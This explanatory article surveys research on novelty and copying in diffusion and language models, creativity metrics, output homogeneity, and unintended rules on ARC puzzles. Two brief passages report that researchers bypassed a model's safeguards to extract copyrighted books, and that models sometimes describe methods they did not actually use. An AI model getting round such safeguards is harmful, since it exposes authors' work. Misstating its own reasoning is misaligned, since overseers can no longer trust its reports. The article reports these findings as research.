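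*How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) uses artificial grammars to study larger structure. A grammar starts with one symbol and replaces it with, say, two symbols from a lower level, then replaces each of those with two more. After four rounds, the string has 16 symbols. Each symbol has several possible replacements, which the researchers call synonyms. The levels imitate how a scene contains objects, objects contain parts, and parts contain edges and colours.

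Favero and colleagues trained diffusion models on strings from such grammars, then checked whether 1,024 generated strings followed the rules at each level. The models learned the rules for neighbouring symbols first and needed more data for each higher level. With too few examples, they produced strings that were correct over every short stretch but not as a whole.

The number of examples needed to learn the rules at level ℓ is proportional to m^(ℓ+1), where m is the number of synonyms for each symbol. For a grammar with four levels, two symbols per replacement, four synonyms and six possible starting symbols, learning the highest level takes a constant times 4⁵ = 1,024 examples. The grammar can produce about 6.4 billion strings.

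The researchers think models find the rules by grouping pieces that occur in similar contexts. Two synonyms are interchangeable, so the same symbols tend to appear around them. In a test with two-level grammars, an algorithm that explicitly grouped pieces this way needed about as many examples as the diffusion model. This supports the explanation but does not show that the model performs the same calculation.

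Favero and colleagues also found that models trained on web text and on ImageNet photographs became coherent over longer stretches as training time or the amount of data increased. This suggests a second possible cause of extra limbs. A network's window may be large enough to cover the whole body, but the network may have been trained on too few examples to learn how many arms a body has. More data would help with that problem but would not widen the window of a network whose design limits it to a few pixels.

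### When models copy

A diffusion model can also come close to the perfect score and start reproducing training images. In 2023, Somepalli and colleagues found copying in trained diffusion models, and Carlini and colleagues found that images repeated in the training data are easier to extract. Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Generation Require Memorization?* that text-guided models memorise individual images even when trained on billions of captioned pictures. The same model can therefore produce both new pictures and copies.

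Memorisation typically becomes more common with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) reports that diffusion models memorise typical examples before unusual ones. One might expect the reverse, because unusual examples remain hard to predict after a model has learned the general rules, and several studies of language models have found that rare texts are over-represented among those memorised.

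Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues trained models on 20,000 strings from the four-level grammar described above, but made some replacements more common than others. The models memorised strings made of common pieces first, even when no string appeared twice in the training set. So removing duplicates, a common remedy for copying, is not enough to prevent it. Datasets with more unusual strings delayed memorisation, especially when the variety was in the higher-level rules.

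The researchers also measured copying of parts. A generated piece may match the training data by chance, so they corrected for the share f of all valid pieces that occur there. If a share c of the pieces a model generates is in the training data, the estimated rate of copying is

λ = (c − f) / (1 − f).

If the training set contains 20% of the valid pieces and 36% of a model's pieces appear in it, then λ is 0.2, as if the model had copied a fifth of its pieces and picked the rest without regard to the training set. Any preference for pieces in the training set makes λ positive, so a positive λ does not prove literal copying.

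Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found a stage at which models overproduced common pieces before they reproduced many whole strings. They link this to the bland, repetitive output people call "slop". They also report early memorisation of typical examples and partial copying in diffusion models trained on images. A picture can therefore contain far more familiar material than a fair sample would, even if a search finds no whole copies.

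Shah and colleagues tried to reduce copying by changing what a model learns at each noise level. The early, noisy steps determine a picture's overall structure, and the late steps fill in the details. Before training, they added noise to each image once and kept the result. For the noisier steps, the model trained only on these noisy versions, which don't contain enough information to recover the originals. For the later steps, it trained on the clean images as usual. The model could therefore copy fine details without copying the layout of a whole picture.

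The researchers report significantly less memorisation with no loss of image quality, in models with and without text prompts. On a set of only 300 face photographs, standard training did not give the best compromise between quality and copying. They also combined their method with an earlier one, and Stable Diffusion 2 then produced new pictures for prompts that had led to copies. Copying thus results at least partly from the training method, and some of it is avoidable.

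### How far the theory reaches

The argument about the perfect score applies to every diffusion model with a finite training set, so commercial image generators can also make new pictures only if they don't learn that score exactly. The evidence for the patch-mosaic formula is much narrower. Kamb and Ganguli tested it on images of about 32 × 32 pixels, and they say more complex images require models with attention and latent spaces. A model with a latent space removes noise from a compressed code rather than from pixels, so a small window in the code may correspond to a large area of the picture.

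In a later talk, *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Kamb and Ganguli reported that the theory's predictions also correlate with the outputs of more powerful diffusion models early in training. Commercial generators are trained well past that stage, and they also follow text prompts, which the formula doesn't cover. An r² of 0.77 for one small network with attention is therefore no substitute for testing the theory on a commercial generator.

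For now, small windows are a well-tested explanation for three-legged trousers in small networks and a plausible one for extra fingers in large networks. Testing the formula on a commercial generator would require its training images, because the formula compares each part of a picture with patches from every training image.

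## How much of a language model's text is new

Researchers check a generated picture for copying by comparing it with the training images. For a language model's output, they search a collection of text for matching sequences of several words, because nearly every individual word that a model writes has appeared before.

### Counting new word sequences

An n-gram is a run of n words, and n-gram novelty is the share of a text's n-grams that do not occur in a reference corpus. For example, the invented sentence "The old clock coughed up a Tuesday" has six pairs of neighbouring words. If the corpus contains all of them except "clock coughed", the novelty for pairs is one in six, or 17%. If the corpus contains only two of the five three-word sequences, "the old clock" and "coughed up a", the novelty at that length is 60%. If it contains none of the four-word sequences, the novelty at that length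 is 100%.

Longer sequences of words are more often new, even in unoriginal writing. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^20 sequences of five words, whereas a corpus of a trillion words contains at most 10^12 of them. Most of the possible sequences are gibberish, but any corpus also lacks many ordinary ones. A novelty score therefore needs a baseline, usually the score of text written by people.

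McCoy and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-2, released in 2019, sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words from its training data. Where its wording was new, the text often had problems with coherence. Merrill and colleagues (2024) studied the Pythia models, whose training text is public. Compared with human writing, a smaller share of the models' sequences longer than four words was new, but a larger share of their shorter sequences was. Larger models also produced less new wording than smaller ones.

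### L-uniqueness and the Creativity Index

*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) combines many sequence lengths in one measure. The measure is built from L-uniqueness, the share of a text's words that are not part of any sequence of L or more words found in the corpus.

In the sentence about the clock, the three-word matches "the old clock" and "coughed up a" cover the first six words. Only "Tuesday" lies outside every match, so the L-uniqueness at that length is one in seven, although most of the three-word sequences were new.

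| Length | New sequences | N-gram novelty | Words outside every match | L-uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 6 | 17% | 0 of 7 | 0% |
| 3 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 1 of 7 | 14% |
| 4 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 7 of 7 | 100% |

The Creativity Index is the sum of a text's L-uniqueness over a range of lengths. For lengths 2 to 4 in this example, it is 0 + 0.14 + 1 = 1.14. Studies of real text start with longer sequences, such as five words. The lower the index, the more of a text someone could rebuild by pasting together snippets from the web.

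Lu and colleagues used the index to compare models with accomplished writers. They took extracts from books, popular modern poems and famous speeches, and had models such as ChatGPT and LLaMA 2 Chat continue from an opening sentence. The reference corpus was 900 million web documents. When they scored a human text, they left out any that contained or quoted it. The human index was 52.2% higher than the models' for novels, 31.1% higher for poems and 115.3% higher for speeches. When the researchers also counted close paraphrases as matches, the gap for novels grew to 102.5%.

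Asking ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference to the index. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer, lowered it by an average of 30.1%, but by only 8.9% when paraphrases counted as matches. Lu and colleagues suspect that this training steers models towards a style people like, which would affect their wording more than their content.

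The human texts came from professionals and historical figures, so these results don't show how models compare with an average writer. Scores on the index may also reflect things other than creativity. Classic literature scored 13.8% higher than books published in 2023. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the classics' complex themes, innovative technique and rich language, but it may be because older English matches fewer web pages.

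### Ratings by professional writers

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) hired 26 professional writers as judges to test whether rare wording is also creative. The researchers collected 50 passages of *New Yorker* fiction, each about 400 words long. Two models with public training data, OLMo and OLMo-2, each wrote 25 passages from summaries of the human ones.

The researchers split the passages into short expressions at the punctuation marks and selected about half of them for rating. Three writers read each passage closely and judged whether each selected expression made sense on its own, made sense in context and was novel. If a writer answered yes to all three, the expression counted as creative for that writer.

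The researchers measured how new an expression's wording was by comparing it with the model's training corpus. For each word, they found the longest run of words directly before it that also appeared in the corpus, then calculated how often the same word came next there. Expressions whose words rarely came next got high scores.

Expressions with rarer wording were more likely to be rated creative, and an increase of one standard deviation in the score nearly doubled the odds. Yet among the quarter of expressions with the highest scores, about 91% of the ratings were not creative. This is weaker evidence against the measure than it seems, because the writers rated only about 7% of expressions as novel overall. Creative expressions with ordinary wording are better evidence against it. About 25% of all creative expressions scored below the average for novelty. One was "Even when you're here,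 you're not here", which a writer praised for showing a narrator's emotional distance.

The odds of being rated creative were half as high for OLMo's expressions as for the human ones, and 0.59 times as high for OLMo-2's. Both models' expressions also fitted their context less well as the wording became rarer, while the human ones showed no such pattern.

A small follow-up with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 gave similar odds, about half those for the human authors. But each model wrote only five passages, and for both models the plausible range is about 0.3 to 0.9 times the human odds. In one of GPT-5's passages, someone speaks "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The wording is new, but a writer judged that it did not work in context.

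### Automatic measures against human judgement

The choice of human texts matters a great deal. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories that people had posted on an online forum with 100 stories by five language models. Human readers gave the two sets almost the same average creativity score, 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the models'. Forum stories are easier to match than *New Yorker* fiction, and the readers may also have had different standards from Saakyan and colleagues' professional writers.

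The Creativity Index's correlation with the human scores for creativity was only 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Tutone and colleagues also had a language model judge the stories. It gave the AI stories higher average marks than the human ones on all 11 scales, and it gave every AI story full marks for creativity.

Automatic measures also disagree with one another. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them on plot summaries, practical problem-solving and research papers. The Creativity Index, which a different group devised, clearly separated plots by people (0.72) from plots by models (0.53). It gave almost the same score to unconventional and conventional uses of household objects (0.76 and 0.75), and the same score to accepted and rejected papers (0.71).

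The Creativity Index's success with plots is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had labelled all the human plots creative and all the machine plots uncreative. They based these labels on an earlier study, which had found the machine plots less varied and worse paced. An index that only recognised machine-written text would have passed this test, and the inventors of the Creativity Index propose using it to detect such text.

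The range of lengths also affects the index. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* found that the difference between two cases could vary by a factor of two depending on whether the lengths were 5 to 7 words or 5 to 11. The clock sentence, for example, has an average L-uniqueness of 0.38 over lengths 2 to 4 but 0.69 over lengths 2 to 7, because every sequence of 5 to 7 words in it is new. A language model used as a judge was unreliable in a different way, giving consistent results in only 40% of cases when it scored the same item three times.

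Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CreativityPrism*, tested 17 models on eight tasks and found that novelty scores often had weak or negative correlations with other scores. They attribute this to each task defining novelty differently. A model's novelty rank on one test is therefore a poor guide to its rank on another.

### Why rare wording is not the same as a new idea

A text can score high on n-gram novelty without containing a new idea, because the score depends on the wording. Rewriting "time is a river" as "the hours are a brook in spate" changes most of the word sequences but keeps the same comparison. A random string of words would get a nearly perfect score without expressing any idea.

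A new idea doesn't require a new sequence of words either, because a familiar phrase can express a new idea in a different context. In Franz Kafka's very short story *Give It Up*, a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up, and turns away. A search for rare word sequences would miss "give it up", but it is a startling answer to a request for directions.

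Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the first part of a Kafka story and had it write 100 continuations. None resembled Kafka's. In 50 of them a policeman told a man to take the second left, in 18 he told him to take the second right, and 16 mentioned a bakery. Someone who read only one continuation might find the bakery a nice detail. All 100 could count as new by n-gram novelty, yet they are conventional and much alike.

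### Measuring repeated plots

Xu and colleagues devised a score for this kind of repetition. They cut a story into segments and, at each point in it, had a model write 20 alternative continuations. For each segment, they then estimated the share p of the continuations from an earlier point that contained a similar event. An event that occurs in ten of the 20 contributes −log(0.5) = 0.69 to the segment's score, and an event that occurs in only one contributes −log(0.05) = 3.00. The score for segment i is a weighted average over the earlier points j:

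score(i) = −Σ λ^j log p(i, j) / Σ λ^j, with λ = 0.9.

Since λ is below 1, the earliest points count most. An event that a model generates after reading only the opening therefore counts as more predictable than one it generates only after reading most of the story.

On 100 stories and plot summaries, human-written segments scored significantly higher than those by GPT-4 or LLaMA-3. The repetition also occurred across models. Scoring LLaMA-3's stories against continuations by GPT-4 raised the scores by only 0.6 for one type of story and 1.6 for the other, compared with a gap of more than 6 between LLaMA-3 and people.

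The score measures how well a language model predicts a plot. Human stories have an advantage because the continuations come from a model rather than from other people. Xu and colleagues did not measure how often people given the same opening would repeat one another's plots.

### Time is a river

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for repetition in a much larger set of models. They took 100 open-ended requests based on what people had asked chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how closely the embeddings pointed in the same direction, with identical texts scoring 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's own answers to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models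 from the same company wrote the same motto, word for word, for a page about success and wealth.

The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two groups of answers on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings. The larger group compared time to a river, and the smaller one compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute both the original study's example and its measurement. They repeated the request for a metaphor about time with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and weavers in 13.6%, less often than sculptors or pickpockets. In a set of answers from the original study, 90.2% mentioned a river and 3.3% mentioned weaving. The answers therefore had one dominant metaphor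 and many rare ones. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

Schaeffer and colleagues' more important objection concerns the measurement. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of randomly paired answers, between 0.1 and 0.2, as a baseline. Most of these pairs respond to different requests, so they share neither a topic nor a format. At least one version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that this is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after the correction. Neither group collected answers from people, who might also mention rivers when asked for a metaphor about time.

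Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changes to the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. The models can produce the rarer metaphors without any special prompt, but they do so mostly in answers that list several. Of the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river.

### People and models on divergent-thinking tests

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 102 people and 22 language models three tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. One test is to list creative uses for an object such as a fork. Another is to start with a given word and keep writing the next word that comes to mind. The third, the Divergent Association Task, is to name ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible.

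For each test, Wenger and Kenett measured how original the individual answers were, based on distances between word meanings. They also measured variety, meaning how far each participant's answers were from those of the others. They used seven models from different developers in their main comparison of variety, to avoid counting closely related models.

| Test | Originality, people | Originality, models | Variety, people | Variety, models |
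|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.696 | 0.711 | 0.738 | 0.459 |
| Chain of words | 0.637 | 0.603 | 0.835 | 0.534 |
| Unrelated nouns | 0.753 | 0.801 | 0.819 | 0.665 |

Individually, the models did about as well as people, but their answers were much more alike. Shared habits of phrasing might explain part of the similarity, so Wenger and Kenett repeated the analysis with one-word answers. The models' answers still varied less, scoring 0.708 for variety compared with 0.850 for people. Demanding bold, original answers and promising $200 for the best score raised the models' variety on the first test from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may differ.

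Tests that score only originality can make a model look more creative than it is. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) reported that GPT-4 beat 96% of people on the Divergent Association Task. The task rewards words that are far apart in meaning without checking whether they are appropriate to anything, so a program that picked random nouns from a dictionary could score well. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) found that two baselines with no creative ability scored higher than a range of leading models.

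Nakajima and colleagues therefore designed a version that measures novelty only among words that suit a given context. On this test, smaller model families often scored as the most creative, while more advanced ones gave more appropriate but less novel answers. The ranking depends on the test in other comparisons too. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) found that leading models matched people in general on a word-association test, but the best people still outscored the best models. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) reviews such comparisons and attributes their contradictory results to differences in method.

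None of these tests requires anyone to develop an idea, or to notice that it is bad and drop it. They also do not show whether a model has seen a similar answer in training. For instance, the alternative uses of a brick are a standard example in psychology, and lists of them are easy to find online.

### When the training data is secret

Checking exactly how much of a model's text is new requires its training corpus, which the developers of most leading models do not disclose. Saakyan and colleagues therefore based their main study on OLMo and OLMo-2, whose training data are public. Searching the public web is a weaker substitute, because wording that has no match there may still come from private data. Even when there is a match, the model may have learned the phrase from another document or put together a common phrase by itself.

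For GPT-4, Lu and colleagues, who devised the Creativity Index, used a different reference corpus, a large collection of text generated by three open models with similar knowledge cut-off dates. The index was 30.3% higher for human novels than for GPT-4's text. This fits the evidence of repetition between models, but the test measures how much GPT-4's text resembles other models' text and doesn't show how much GPT-4 took from its training data.

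Researchers can sometimes prove copying without access to the corpus by getting a model to recite a known book. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues gave open models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. For Llama 3.1 70B, this probability was above one half for about 42% of the first Harry Potter book. An even chance of getting all 50 tokens right requires an average probability of about 98.6% per token, so lucky guesses cannot explain the result. The models had memorised far less of most books in the study.

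In 2026, Ahmed and colleagues showed that some commercial models could reproduce books too, despite safeguards against it. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced large parts of the first Harry Potter book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced some books almost in full, but only after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 produced a small part and then refused to continue.

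A language model that can recite a book can still write new sentences, just as an image model that copies training pictures can still make new ones. The researchers chose famous books and wrote prompts meant to trigger copying, so their results are weak evidence of how much a model copies in an ordinary answer.

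## Abstract puzzles solved by rules nobody intended

The designer of an abstract puzzle usually has a single rule in mind, so researchers can compare it with the rule a model outputs. They can't make this comparison when a model writes a story, because a story has no correct ending.

The best-known puzzles of this kind are in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only ideas that nearly all people share, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

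Language models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. In an invented puzzle, each input is a row of three squares and the output is one square.

| | Colours | Digits | Middle square | Middle number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | red, green, yellow | 2 3 4 | green | green |
| Second example | magenta, grey, blue | 6 5 1 | grey | grey |
| First test | blue, yellow, cyan | 1 4 8 | yellow | yellow |
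| Second test | cyan, blue, yellow | 8 1 4 | blue | yellow |

The intended rule is to output the colour in the middle. Another rule, to output the digit that comes second in order of size, fits both examples and passes the first test but fails the second test. Someone looking at coloured squares would be unlikely to think of this rule, because the digits are arbitrary labels for the colours.

Models do generate unintended rules. On a similar puzzle, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced the correct output, and its stated rule was to find the least frequent values, sort them and return the second smallest.

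### Scoring the rule as well as the answer

That example comes from *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which studied how often models solve puzzles with rules the designers did not intend. The study used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles published in 2023. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, or 480 items in total.

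The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. For each item, a model had one attempt to give an output grid and state its rule in words. For the human comparison, they used data from the 2023 study, whose participants saw coloured grids and also wrote down their rules.

When given the grids as text and allowed a medium amount of reasoning, o3 got 77.1% of the items right, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. People got 73% right. Accepting correct grids in the wrong format would have raised Claude's score to 72.5%. Letting the models run Python code lowered all three scores slightly.

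The researchers then classified each rule by hand as intended if it captured the designers' concept, unintended if it fitted the examples without capturing that concept, or incorrect if it did not fit the examples. When four researchers independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs agreed on an average of 84.8% of them. The table covers only correct answers from models that received the grids as text and could use Python.

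| | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |

Gemini and o3 gave an unintended rule with about a fifth of their correct answers. The paper's main figure for o3, about 27%, also includes incorrect rules. Many of the rules people gave were too unclear to classify, but only 3.9% of the rest were unintended.

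The results for wrong answers suggest that many of the unintended rules were shortcuts that fitted the examples but failed on the next grid, rather than odd ways of describing the right transformation. Combined with the table, they show that o3 produced the correct grid for about 96% of the items on which it stated an intended rule, but only about 55% of those on which it stated an unintended one.

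Some unintended rules are harder to catch. In one puzzle, several shapes overlap and the task is to find the one at the bottom of the pile. Claude looked for the colour with the lowest density, the number of its cells divided by the area of the smallest box around them. A partly covered shape has cells missing, so this worked on the examples and would have worked on all the test grids. The rule would fail on a pile whose top shape was full of holes.

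### Whether models use the rules they state

These findings depend on the rules the models stated, and a model can describe a method it did not use, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described carrying the 1. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule matched the grid that came with it, and more than 90% did. This check rules out careless explanations, but it can't show that the rule produced the grid, because Haiku's account also matched its answer, 95.

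A model's rule for a given puzzle often changes from one run to the next. In three runs on 48 items, a model's rules fell into the same class every time for only about 55% of the items it answered. The overall share of rules in each class hardly changed between runs, so these shares are more reliable than any single example.

The comparison with people has a further weakness, because people saw colours while the models received digits, which lend themselves to rules about numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given digits would take the same shortcuts. They object to the common claim that ARC scores, which models also earned with digits, are evidence of humanlike abstraction.

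### When pictures hide a correct rule

The researchers also showed the models pictures of the grids. None of the three got more than 7% of the items right without Python, but o3 reached 29.2% with it, probably because it could run image-analysis software.

The models stated an intended rule more often than they gave a correct answer. With Python, o3 stated one for 40.0% of the items but got 29.2% right. The figures were 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini, and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude. The models often misread the pictures, for instance by getting the size of the grid wrong, and such errors affected 49% of o3's classifiable responses and 77% of Gemini's. A response can state the right rule and still give a wrong grid if it misplaces a shape.

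Accuracy therefore overstated how often the models found the intended abstraction when they received the items as text, and understated it when they received them as pictures. Pictures were still harder by either measure. For example, o3 stated an intended rule for about 57% of the items as text, and for fewer as pictures.

### Replacing the digits

If a model relies on the digits, changing them should lower its accuracy. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with a symbol such as "!" or "&" and tested GPT-5.2 twice on the public puzzles from ARC (now called ARC-AGI-1) and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Average accuracy fell from 79.0% to 65.2% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23.0% to 15.1% on ARC-AGI-2.

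The researchers conclude that training on ARC puzzles has fitted models such as GPT-5.2 too closely to the usual digits. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to process, but this experiment did not test that separately. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that runs the ARC competitions, gives other evidence that models know the format. It describes a model that referred to "Green (3)" in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. This strongly suggests that ARC puzzles were in the training data, but not that the model took a numerical shortcut.

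### Letter strings in a new alphabet

Researchers have debated the same issue using a simpler kind of puzzle. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to? The usual answer is *ijl*, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) found that GPT-3 solved such puzzles about as accurately as people, and argued that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in large language models.

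GPT-3's training text contained the ordinary alphabet many times, and probably letter puzzles too. Critics therefore kept the puzzles and changed the alphabet. Suppose a new alphabet begins *m, t, a, q, f, z*. If *mta* changes to *mtq*, with the last letter replaced by the next one in the alphabet, then *taq* should change to *taf*. A solver that still uses the ordinary alphabet would answer *tar*.

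Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, gave GPT-3 and people puzzles with an invented alphabet and with steps of two letters instead of one. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used shuffled alphabets and symbol alphabets, and included newer GPT models. According to the summary in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), people generally coped with the new alphabets, while the GPT models had more trouble with them than with the standard one, although a solver with a general idea of "the next letter" should do about as well with either.

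In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb and colleagues replied that the altered puzzles also test counting. To find the next letter in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to locate the current letter in a list and move along it, and language models are known to count badly. GPT-4 solved the shuffled-alphabet puzzles roughly as well as people when it could run code to count, and did significantly worse when it couldn't.

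This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule and that its wrong answers came at least partly from mistakes in applying it. Similarly, o3 stated correct rules for pictures it misread. The result does not show that GPT-3 had found a general rule in the original study. People solved the altered puzzles without code, so the critics' finding that the models were less robust than people still holds.

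These experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. A 2026 study, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested small open models from the Gemma and Qwen families, but only with the ordinary alphabet. Given two worked examples, they mostly succeeded at moving the last letter one step forward, but even in this familiar alphabet they had more trouble moving the first letter one step back. The Gemma model got that letter right only 23.6% of the time, though it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. Larger current models may not have this problem.

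### Word problems with new names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to school arithmetic. They took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a widely used public collection, and generated 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. The variants required the same reasoning as the originals, but the 25 models they tested tended to do worse on them. They concluded that language models lacked genuine logical reasoning.

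Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reanalysed the experiment with 20 of the open models. Fifty variants of one problem are not independent evidence, because a hard problem remains hard in every variant. After accounting for this, they found a statistically significant change in only eight models. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although the 2024 paper had said that the range of numbers did not increase significantly. Adjusting for the size of the numbers removed the effect in four of the eight models.

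Multiplying wrongly after setting up a problem correctly is a different kind of mistake from following a remembered solution. Długosz and colleagues found signs of several kinds of failure, including trouble keeping track of which number belongs to which object. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral were the only models for which they found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data.

Their analysis weakens the general claim made in 2024 but does not show that the other 12 models were unaffected, since a small drop is easy to miss with 100 original problems. It also leaves out the harder variants and those with irrelevant clauses, which Mirzadeh and colleagues tested separately. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is recent.

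The look of a problem can still mislead newer models. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares riddles that depend on a trick with riddles that have none. Claude Opus 4.6 got 98.8% of the trick riddles right but only 30.1% of those without a trick, and GPT-5.4 got 91.1% and 43.5%. GPT-5.4 looked for an inventive answer in 68.4% of its attempts at riddles without a trick. Most riddles in ordinary text do have one, so the rule "look for the trick" would work on nearly all familiar riddles.

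### Putting one rule to several uses

Someone who has worked out the rule of an ARC puzzle should be able to do more with it than fill in one grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) devised five further tasks in *PotARCin*. A model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and find a possible input for a given output grid.

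The researchers tested five models from 2026 on 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the correct grid for 87.6% of the puzzles but passed all five further tasks for only 37.6%. Accuracy on output grids was also a poor guide to how models ranked on the five tasks together. MiniMax M2.5 produced more correct grids than Kimi K2.5 (72.9% to 63.4%) but passed all five tasks on fewer puzzles (20.6% to 38.6%). On 50 new handmade puzzles, no model passed all five tasks for more than 8% of them.

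Requiring success on all five tasks lowers any solver's score. A solver with an independent 85% chance on each task would pass all five 44% of the time. *PotARCin* also has no formal human baseline, and the models mostly ran with little reasoning. The inconsistencies are more informative than the totals, because a model sometimes wrote a correct program for a puzzle and then misjudged an example of the same rule. Each task began in a new conversation, so the model may have inferred different rules in different conversations, as in the repeated runs on ConceptARC.

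Testing a rule on more grids gives similar results. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the 16 ConceptARC concepts, and gave each of 1,600 puzzles ten test grids instead of three. Qwen3.5-27B, the best open model they tested, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid for 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23.2%.

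If the model had solved either all of a puzzle's grids or none, the last two figures would both have been 63.5%. If its successes had been independent of the puzzle, it would have solved all ten grids only about 1% of the time. The results lie in between, which suggests that the model often used a rule that worked for some grids, or applied a good rule unreliably.

Three examples may fit too many rules. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on their puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles, and with 24 examples it did so for 58.3%. Extra examples can rule out a surface rule, just as the second test grid does in the puzzle with three squares.

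The researchers also examined the internal representations of Qwen3.5-27B, which grouped puzzles by operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, more clearly than by concept, such as "inside and outside". They did not alter these representations to see whether the answers changed, so the grouping may play no part in how the model solves the puzzles.

### What a score of 95% leaves open

Scores on the newer ARC tests have risen quickly. On ARC-AGI-2, they rose from 3.0% in the May 2025 paper by Chollet and colleagues that introduced the test to 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra in a table OpenAI published in September 2026.

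A score that high limits how often a model can rely on poor rules. Suppose that unintended rules succeed 55% of the time, as o3's did on ConceptARC, that intended rules always succeed, and that a model gets one attempt at each puzzle. A model that scores 95% could then have used unintended rules on at most 11% of the puzzles. But this limit does not apply to unintended rules that work on every grid in the test, such as Claude's rule about density. Detecting those requires grids on which they give different answers from the intended rules.

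Practice on similar puzzles also makes the scores harder to interpret. The official scores come from private puzzles, so a model can't have memorised the answers. But *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the latest version of the test, describes how a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The paper suggests that this has happened with leading models, by accident or on purpose. A model trained this way may have learned the intended rules, but its score would show how well it handles a familiar kind of puzzle, whereas Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns an unfamiliar one.

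ARC-AGI-3 makes such practice harder by replacing the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to discover the controls and the goal by trying things out. A false rule is likely to fail sooner in a game than in a static puzzle, because every move tests a prediction.

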